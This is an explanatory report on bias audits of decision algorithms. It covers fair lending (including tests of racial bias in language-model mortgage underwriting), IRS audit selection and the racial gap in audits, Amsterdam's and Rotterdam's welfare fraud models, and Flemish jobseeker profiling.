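Checking every possible model is usually infeasible. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) present a method for models that add up points for each characteristic. It either finds such a model with a smaller gap at an acceptable error rate or proves that none exists. That proof could help a lender defend itself, but it covers only that type of model and that set of data, so a more flexible model might still do better.

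Which group a lender appears to favour can depend on the test. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers earned less profit than loans to others, and loans to men earned less than loans to women. It therefore concluded that the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. A lender could favour Black borrowers by this test and still approve a smaller share of Black applicants. Including race and sex in the model could correct the errors in predicted risk, but the law forbids it.

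### Apple Card and Earnest

New York's financial regulator investigated whether the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, discriminated against women. In 2019 a software developer had complained publicly that the card gave him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

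Relman Colfax chose not to adjust for credit characteristics when it measured gaps between groups in Upstart's lending. If women have shorter credit histories, for example, comparing them only with men whose histories are equally short removes any effect of the model's reliance on credit history length. The adjusted comparison is a good test of whether a bank treats similar applicants alike, but it cannot show whether a different model would have served the bank as well and approved more women.

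In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The attorney general alleged that its refinancing model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. A separate rule had automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and oversee their use. Upstart also judged borrowers partly by their college, but it opened its model to outsiders by agreement, while Earnest changed its practices under a state settlement.

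### Language models as underwriters

A language model given a loan application may respond to race even though nobody trained it to predict default. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, using a paired audit like those in emergency triage. They varied the stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked models to recommend a decision and an interest rate.

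The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. The gap was largest for risky loans. At a credit score of 640, the main model approved about 95% of White applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio below 0.85. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than White applicants to have the same chance of approval. The pattern appeared in several generations of models from three developers.

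Telling the model to decide without bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. The same may not be true of other tasks, since a similar instruction widened the racial gap in most of the teams of triage models. A lender also would not normally tell a model the applicant's race. A more realistic audit would vary names, addresses or colleges, from which a model might infer race.

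The models in this experiment are now well behind the best available. Newer models may have smaller gaps, as they do for pain treatment, or gaps at least as large, as GPT-5 did in emergency care. A lender considering a newer model would need to repeat the test on it and check its forecasts against actual repayments.

### US law in December 2026

Lenders now face much less legal pressure to look for less discriminatory models. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It published a largely unchanged final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

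Intentional discrimination remains illegal. A lender still may not use race or sex as an input, or a close substitute that is predictive mainly because of its link to race or sex. The new rule thus keeps the ban on the most direct way of correcting a model but removes the regulation's support for requiring a better alternative.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups. During the monitoring, Upstart had proposed one with lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The consumer law group NCLC says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

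The CFPB cannot repeal the Act itself, and courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under it before the rule changed. It is unclear whether they will now adopt the bureau's reading (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such lawsuit, and neither seems to have had a final ruling by early December.

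The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage borrowers, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. But for personal loans like those on Upstart's platform, federal regulators no longer press lenders to search for a less discriminatory model, and whether anyone looks for one depends largely on the state, private lawsuits and the lender.

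## US tax audits: what the selection rule is told to find

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race, so it cannot use race to select returns for audit, but it audits Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of everyone else. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured this gap and traced much of it to the IRS's choice of which errors to look for. A first version came out in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

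### The size of the gap

The researchers had 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. They estimated each taxpayer's race from surname and neighbourhood, as lending audits do, and also from first name.

The researchers then calculated audit rates with both methods from the lending example. Fractional counting makes a gap look too small. Fitting a line makes it look too big if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often when their names and neighbourhoods are more distinctively Black, for instance because those taxpayers are poorer. If both of these errors occur, the true gap lies between the two results. The researchers checked this on 2.5 million returns that they matched to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. It held overall and among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

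| Taxpayers | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, not Black |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24–1.71% | 0.36–0.43% |
| Claimed the EITC | 2.99–3.73% | 0.85–1.04% |
| Did not claim it | 0.40–0.47% | 0.29–0.30% |

The EITC is a tax credit for people with low or moderate earnings, worth up to $6,143 in 2014. It is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. The IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. By the researchers' preferred calculation, this difference in claiming explains only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. About 70% comes from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. The gap among claimants was widest for single men with dependents.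 In this group, the IRS audited 7.73% of Black claimants and 3.46% of the others, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023).

### Random audits

A higher audit rate could be justified if Black claimants underreported more tax. This is hard to check because the IRS normally learns what someone owed only by auditing them, which is an example of the selective labels problem. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns every year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. These audits reveal errors in returns that its usual selection rules would never have picked. A lender could get similar evidence only by lending to a random selection of the people it normally refuses.

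Elzayn and colleagues compared the returns that the IRS had chosen to audit with nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. If 10% of a group underreports by a certain amount, but 20% of the group's audited members do, the IRS audits those people at twice the group's average rate. By this method, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting, so differences in the amount owed cannot fully explain the gap.

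### Four simulated rules

The researchers then used the random audits to test other ways of choosing EITC returns:

1. They took the randomly audited returns that claimed the credit, for which they knew the true errors.
2. They trained a random forest on four fifths of these returns to predict the size of the error, using information available to the IRS when it selects returns. They applied the model to the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths until every return had a prediction.
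3. They ranked the returns by predicted error and selected from the top until they reached 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS really audited.
4. They added up the errors in the selected returns and estimated the audit rate for each racial group.

They did this for two targets: all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income, and only the money overclaimed through the EITC and two other refundable credits. For each target, they also ranked returns by the true amounts. This shows what perfect prediction would achieve, though no agency could do it in practice. The dollar figures are national estimates for one year.

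| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, not Black | Errors found | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.30 billion | $13 million |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $3.98 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.11 billion | $134 million |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.86 billion | $99 million |

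By the same measure, the IRS's actual audit rates were 3.0% for Black claimants and 1.0% for others, close to the first row. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, but according to public documents, its main programme for auditing EITC returns looks for people who don't qualify for credits. That aim and the similarity to the first row are good, though indirect, evidence that the choice of target contributes to the gap.

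Selecting audits by predicted total underreporting would find almost 80% more money than selecting the same number by predicted credit overclaims. It would also find about twice as much as the IRS's actual audits, according to an account of the paper's first version on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing.

The two targets lead to audits of different people. Suppose one claimant hides business income to avoid $12,000 in tax and collect a $3,000 credit. Another wrongly claims a $5,000 credit for a child who lives elsewhere. A rule based only on credits ranks the second person higher, although the first owes three times as much.

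In the random audits, between 27% and 31% of Black claimants had listed a dependent who did not qualify, compared with 15–16% of others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Black parents are less likely to be married, and someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child may not be allowed to claim the child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

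Changing the target would reverse the gap, because the IRS would then audit other EITC claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Combining these rates with the audit rates for people who don't claim the EITC gives an overall rate of about 0.4% for Black taxpayers and 0.5% for others. Whether that is fair depends on whether the IRS should base audits on the money owed or audit each group at the same rate.

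### Counting errors or counting dollars

An agency can also have a model predict how likely a return is to be wrong, rather than how much tax is underreported. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of a $400 error and another has a 60% chance of a $10,000 error. Auditing the first yields $380 on average and auditing the second yields $6,000, so ranking by expected dollars selects the second, while ranking by likelihood of error selects the first. Ranking by dollars does not have to mean auditing many honest people, since 90% of the returns selected by predicted total underreporting did contain underreported tax.

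In the first version of the study, a model that predicted whether someone had underreported by at least $100 selected Black claimants more often than others, while a model that predicted the amount selected them less often. Elzayn and colleagues therefore wrote that trying to minimise audits that find nothing is one of the policies that raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers.

The later version qualifies this. Predicting errors instead of dollars did lead to more audits of Black claimants relative to others when the target was total underreporting, but it reduced the gap when the target was credit overclaims. The choice between those two targets therefore seems to matter more than the choice between predicting errors and predicting dollars.

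The IRS tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. The GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, points out that this measure is flawed because the IRS closes a case as a "change", as if it had found an error, when someone does not answer its letters. A rule that selects people who don't respond can therefore look accurate even if many of them filed correct returns. IRS officials told the GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

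### Did better prediction widen the gap?

Moving from predicted to true amounts narrowed the gap in audit rates under both targets. For credit overclaims, the gap fell from 1.75 to 1.08 percentage points, and Black claimants were still audited more. For total underreporting, it fell from 1.26 to 0.89 points, and other claimants were still audited more.

Black claimants' audit rate fell from 2.84% to 2.31% when the target was credits, but rose from 0.45% to 0.74% when it was total underreporting. Because the number of audits is fixed, a better prediction that reduces audits of one group must increase audits of another. This is an outcome loss for the second group, although the additional audits go to people who owe large sums.

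Part of the gap under the credit target came from prediction errors. The model selected 2.2% of the Black claimants whom perfect prediction would not have selected, compared with 0.9% of other claimants. Missing records may be one cause. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child is related to the person claiming them, and the father's details were missing for 54% of returns from Black claimants and 37% of others. The mother's details were missing about equally often for both groups.

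Perfect prediction is an extreme test, and a slightly better model might not move the gap in the same direction. Elzayn and colleagues also tried a more realistic change, removing six inputs strongly related to race from the model that predicts credit overclaims. At the real audit rate, the model performed about as well as before, and the gap was substantially smaller. The IRS may use different inputs, so it cannot assume that removing the same six would work.

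The IRS could have found more money and audited Black claimants less often by changing what its selection rule was told to find. Even if it had kept looking for overclaimed credits, a better model could have reduced the racial gap in audit rates. This is evidence that accuracy and equity need not conflict.

### The low cost of postal audits

The IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail. In a mail audit, it usually asks for documents on one or two points, such as proof that a child lives with the claimant. An EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

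Taxpayers spend about 30 hours on a postal audit. In about two thirds of audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, the IRS withholds the refund until the audit ends. Claimants who don't reply usually lose the credit.

Business returns would make up 93% of audits under the rule that predicts total underreporting, compared with 3% under the rule that predicts credit overclaims. The extra audit work would cost $121 million a year and find another $1.8 billion, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. Under a much higher cost estimate, based on the time random audits take, it would still find about $6 per extra dollar.

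An agency that wants the highest return on each dollar would nevertheless choose the postal audits, because the credit rule finds about $177 per dollar spent and the total underreporting rule about $31. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which studied income rather than race, found that selecting audits purely for return on investment concentrated them almost entirely on lower-income taxpayers. But a high return on a small sum can bring in less money overall. When Elzayn and colleagues ranked tax returns by the errors found minus the cost of the audit, the racial pattern was almost the same as in the table.

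These comparisons count the errors auditors find, not the money the IRS collects. The IRS can easily refuse to pay a credit, but a business owner may appeal a tax bill or never pay it, so the advantage of looking for total underreporting is probably smaller than it appears. The IRS would also need more experienced auditors or have to audit fewer returns. In a simulation that kept business returns at their actual share of audits, predicting total underreporting selected more Black claimants than it did without that limit, but still fewer than the IRS's actual audits or the credit rule.

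### What the IRS changed

Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. In a May 2023 letter to the Senate, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel accepted that the agency may audit Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate and said it was considering whether to select returns for "broader tax issues". He later confirmed the disparity and said the agency had begun to change its algorithms, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 the IRS had sharply reduced EITC audits and changed how it selected them.

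In one of the changes, the IRS began adjusting its selection of EITC returns as they arrive, picking the cases likely to be most productive, according to an advisory committee's letter published by the Treasury Department (2024). It had been selecting a fixed number, even though people who file early in the tax season differ from those who file late. It is unclear from the letter whether "productive" means more overclaimed credits or more unpaid tax of any kind, the choice that mattered most in the simulations.

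Nobody seems to have published a new estimate of the racial gap since these changes, and the study's most recent figures are for tax year 2018. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

The IRS also has fewer people to do complex audits. It lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Williamson and Chen, 2026, *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*), and its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). The estimated share of refundable credit payments that were improper rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The staff losses and the higher rate of improper payments could both push the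 agency back towards cheap postal audits of people who claim credits.

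## Welfare fraud checks in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam checked its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, for unequal errors before letting it affect anyone, whereas Elzayn and colleagues measured the racial gap in IRS audits after the agency had been selecting returns that way for years. The city found a bias against migrants and corrected it. It then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, found new gaps and abandoned the model.

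Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results.

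### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first check, so that investigators could examine fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of them.

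Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is a looser target than fraud. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows staff how much each input adds to a score. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

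A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checks whether the flag is justified, another then investigates, and a third decides on the benefit.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, though caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise.

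### Bias in the first version

Lighthouse Reports published four ways of comparing the first version's flags for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

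The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the groups' different base rates help explain this. The published figures imply that the city's labels marked 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others as worth investigating. The same figures imply that the model was about 60% accurate for Dutch applicants and 58% accurate for the others, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found almost no gap.

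The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is easier to meet for a group in which many people warrant investigation, since fewer of its members can be wrongly flagged. If the non-Dutch figure had fallen to 13.7%, matching the Dutch figure, about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

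The city tested the model on recent applications, made between April 2021 and March 2022. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

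The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, which was the opposite of the model's bias.

### How reweighting worked

The city tried to correct the nationality gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had labelled worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom staff had not, and less weight to the other two groups.

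Suppose the training data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 400 of the Western applicants and 600 of the non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. A developer could give a weight of 1.25 to Western applicants with that label and non-Western applicants without it, and a weight of 0.83 to everyone else. The 400 investigation-worthy Western applicants then count as 500, and the 600 non-Western ones count as about 500. In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

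This matters even though nationality was not an input. If non-Western applicants more often had several past addresses, for example, the original model could treat several addresses as a sign of risk partly because those applicants had them, a link that reweighting weakens.

On the earlier data, it made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged almost equal and eliminated the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. At that point, the city seemed to have both an average gain and smaller gaps by nationality.

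The correction widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Among applicants who did not need investigating, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked results for parents. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, because the city had corrected only for nationality.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could also hide unequal treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The journalists received totals for one attribute at a time, so their figures cannot show whether this happened.

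### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias changed direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

According to the journalists, the model also did no better than caseworkers. It flagged more applications than they had, but these were about as likely to need investigating as the ones caseworkers flagged, which means more people investigated unnecessarily.

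The city gives a more favourable summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, but calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Both accounts could be right if they used different measures. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and a model flags 150, 80 of them wrongly. The share of wrong flags falls from 55% to about 53%, but 25 more people face a needless investigation. I give more weight to the journalists' account because it is based on counts of right and wrong flags that the city supplied.

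The comparison itself is also in some doubt because two accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, while the article republished by the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. If the model did replace the check, the city could compare the model's results only with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants.

The pilot was too small to measure the gaps precisely. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% interval would run from about 7% less likely to about 60% more likely. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance. Results for groups defined by more than one trait, such as Dutch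 mothers, would be even less precise.

The pilot gives some evidence that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Caseworkers had done the same, and the pilot cannot show that women did worse under the model than they would have under caseworkers. It is also a poor test of whether an average gain hides a group loss, because the average gain is disputed.

### Why the correction did not hold

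Lighthouse Reports could not establish why performance changed so much. The threshold was probably part of the problem. A model trained on data in which half the cases warrant investigation tends to score ordinary applicants too high, because few of them warrant it. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people, but that would not necessarily have changed which groups it wrongly flagged most.

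Wrongly flagging equal shares of each group in one set of applicants also does not guarantee equal shares in another. If reweighting had brought both groups to 13.7%, the rates in the first version's data imply that the model would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 34% of the non-Dutch ones. Among new applicants, if only 10% of each group needed investigating, it would wrongly flag 23% of all Dutch applicants and 31% of all non-Dutch applicants. This change would disadvantage non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot disadvantaged Dutch applicants, so something else must have changed too.

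On the earlier data, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. This reversal happened after the reweighting, so reweighting cannot explain it. The likely causes are different applicants, different staff judgements about which flags were justified, or chance.

The correction for nationality could easily go wrong when the applicants differed from those in past cases. The model never saw nationality, so the correction depended on how nationality was related to inputs such as assets and addresses in those cases. If those relationships were different in 2023, the same weights could correct too much or too little, much as fairness corrections for chest X-ray models often failed at new hospitals.

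The judgements may also have changed. For the earlier applications, specialists had re-examined the people the first version flagged. The reweighted version would have flagged some different people, for whom the city may have had only a caseworker's original opinion. In the pilot, staff checked the people the reweighted version flagged. It wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals most, as caseworkers had. This may be a coincidence, but whether staff applied the label differently to different groups is worth checking.

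The city might have caught the problem earlier by running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its flags, as it had done with the first version. Staff would still have needed to investigate some unflagged applications to find cases the model had missed.

### Rotterdam's model, one trait at a time

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The model used much more personal information than Amsterdam's, with 315 inputs that included age, sex, command of Dutch and the length of the person's last relationship. Fifty-four were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The model registered only whether a caseworker had written a general comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

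Rotterdam's model was trained on 12,707 past investigations. Half of them had found a violation, which could be an honest mistake, whereas random checks found violations in only about 21% of cases. The training data included just 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the risk score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores.

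Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists obtained and tested the model. After long negotiations, Rotterdam handed over the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts.

The journalists made two copies of the data and changed one trait for everyone, for example making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They kept all other inputs the same, as in the paired audits of language models, and compared the scores. They counted a person as flagged if their score would have been in the top 10% of the original data. They then repeated the test, changing several traits at once.

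| Comparison | How much more likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mother with money problems instead of a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother instead of a single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

The method separates the effect of a trait from the effects of other traits correlated with it. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall. When the journalists changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the share flagged was only 1.09 times the usual 10%. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from other traits, such as having been in a relationship.

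The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) shows how these effects add up. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, and people ranked above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing his sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places, having two children by another 2,134, being single after a long relationship by 3,267, and having trouble paying bills by 1,959. Together these changes raised the rank to 28,717, past the cut-off, though no single change would have been enough. A migrant man who spoke Arabic, shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and had a caseworker who doubted he would find a job ranked almost the same.

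These tests show which traits raised the score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations, so the journalists could not compare error rates. Some of their invented people may also have had combinations of traits that rarely occur in practice.

Rotterdam tested its model's accuracy more carefully than Amsterdam did. In a 2017 trial, it investigated 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without telling investigators who was in which group. The city's own report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), says that 40% of the high-scoring group had their benefit stopped or had to repay money, compared with 31% of the random group. That difference could be due to chance, but the difference in stopped benefits alone, 22.5% against 8.9%, was statistically significant.

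The city did not publish these results by group, so the trial cannot show whether the model was less accurate for women or migrants. Women made up 44% of the high-scoring group and 58% of the random group, so this version selected men more often. The 2020–21 version, which the journalists tested, selected women more often. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so an audit of one version could not be relied on to describe the next.

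### Objections and the city's case

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead.

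Some of these objections would have remained even with better error rates. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct. De Zwart questioned using people's past behaviour to predict conduct he considers unpredictable, and asked why the city did not look instead for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that offering a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

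Amsterdam had good reason to try the model. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, and its caseworkers were still sending many people to investigators unnecessarily. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep them out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city expected the model to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

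Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Caseworkers went back to making the first check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this process had biases of its own. The city promised a report on those biases but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

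## Profiling jobseekers: does a more accurate model misjudge migrants more often?

In Amsterdam, a wrong flag led to a needless investigation. Public employment offices use similar scores, but their flags often bring help, such as training or more time with an adviser. An office cannot afford intensive help for everyone who loses a job, and if it waits a year to see who is still unemployed, the help comes late. Many offices therefore use profiling, which means estimating, when someone registers, how likely that person is to stay out of work for a long time.

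The models learn from past jobseekers, using what the office knew when they registered, such as age, education, previous jobs and earlier unemployment. Australia and the United States have used such models since the 1990s. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) cites AUCs between 0.63 and 0.83 for the models in various countries, so even the better ones misjudge many people.

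### When a wrong flag helps and when it harms

If a high-risk flag brings the offer of a free course, a false positive (flagging someone who would soon have found a job anyway) costs the office money but does the jobseeker little harm. Failing to flag someone who needed the course is the more serious error.

The balance changes if the course is compulsory. Kentucky ranks people who claim unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by their risk of using up their entitlement, according to *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021). The state summons those with a score of 20 to mandatory training, then those with 19, and so on until the budget runs out. A jobseeker wrongly classed as high-risk has to attend a course that may get in the way of looking for work.

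Austria planned to give less support to jobseekers with the worst prospects. Under such a scheme, someone whose prospects the model wrongly rates as poor gets less help.

Van Landeghem and colleagues stress that these models predict who will stay unemployed, not who would benefit from a particular programme. Even a jobseeker who is correctly flagged may therefore not benefit from help.

### The Flemish model and two simpler rules

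*Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (Desiere and Struyven, 2020) audits a machine learning model from the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The service was replacing its rule-based profiling with this model, and the audit covers the January 2018 version. The model predicts whether a jobseeker will find work lasting at least 28 days within six months. Its inputs include work experience, earlier unemployment, languages, studies, age and how often the person updates their CV on the service's website. It does not use the person's origin, although language skills partly reveal it.

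The audit covered all 288,765 people who registered as new jobseekers in 2016, and compared three ways of labelling 33.8% of them high-risk:

- a lottery
- a rule that flags everyone with a low level of education
- the model, flagging everyone to whom it gave less than a 45% chance of finding work.

*The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence* (Struyven, 2020) gives the results by origin. The false positive rate here is the share of people flagged among those who found work.

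| | Lottery | Low-education rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of the two false positive rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

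Among jobseekers who found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as those of Belgian origin to have been labelled high-risk by the model. Desiere and Struyven conclude that profiling involves a trade-off between accuracy and equity, which Struyven calls inherent to any form of profiling.

The model misjudged jobseekers of foreign origin who found work less often than the education rule did. Their false positive rate fell by four points, while the rate for people of Belgian origin fell by more than eight, so both the gap and the ratio between the two rates grew even though both groups did better. Overall accuracy rose by 14.5 points for people of foreign origin and 6.0 for people of Belgian origin, which closed the gap in accuracy.

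The lottery is the only alternative in the table that wrongly flagged fewer job-finders of foreign origin than the model. It treats the two groups equally by this measure, but it was wrong about half of all jobseekers and wrongly flagged more than twice as many job-finders of Belgian origin as the model.

The education rule is also easy to beat. Junquera and Kern (2024), in *From rules to forests*, object that the rules employment offices use can be much more complex, so the study does not show how the model compares with a good set of rules.

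### How much comes from different unemployment rates?

The ratio of false positive rates depends heavily on how many people in each group stay out of work, although Struyven argues that it does not depend on existing inequalities in the data. We can calculate those shares from the lottery's results, because a random label is right at a predictable rate. About 45% of jobseekers of Belgian origin and 63% of those of foreign origin failed to find work within six months.

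Based on these shares and the figures in the table, an estimated 70% of flagged people of Belgian origin and 75% of flagged people of foreign origin stayed out of work. As with COMPAS, a high-risk label was at least as reliable for the group with more false positives.

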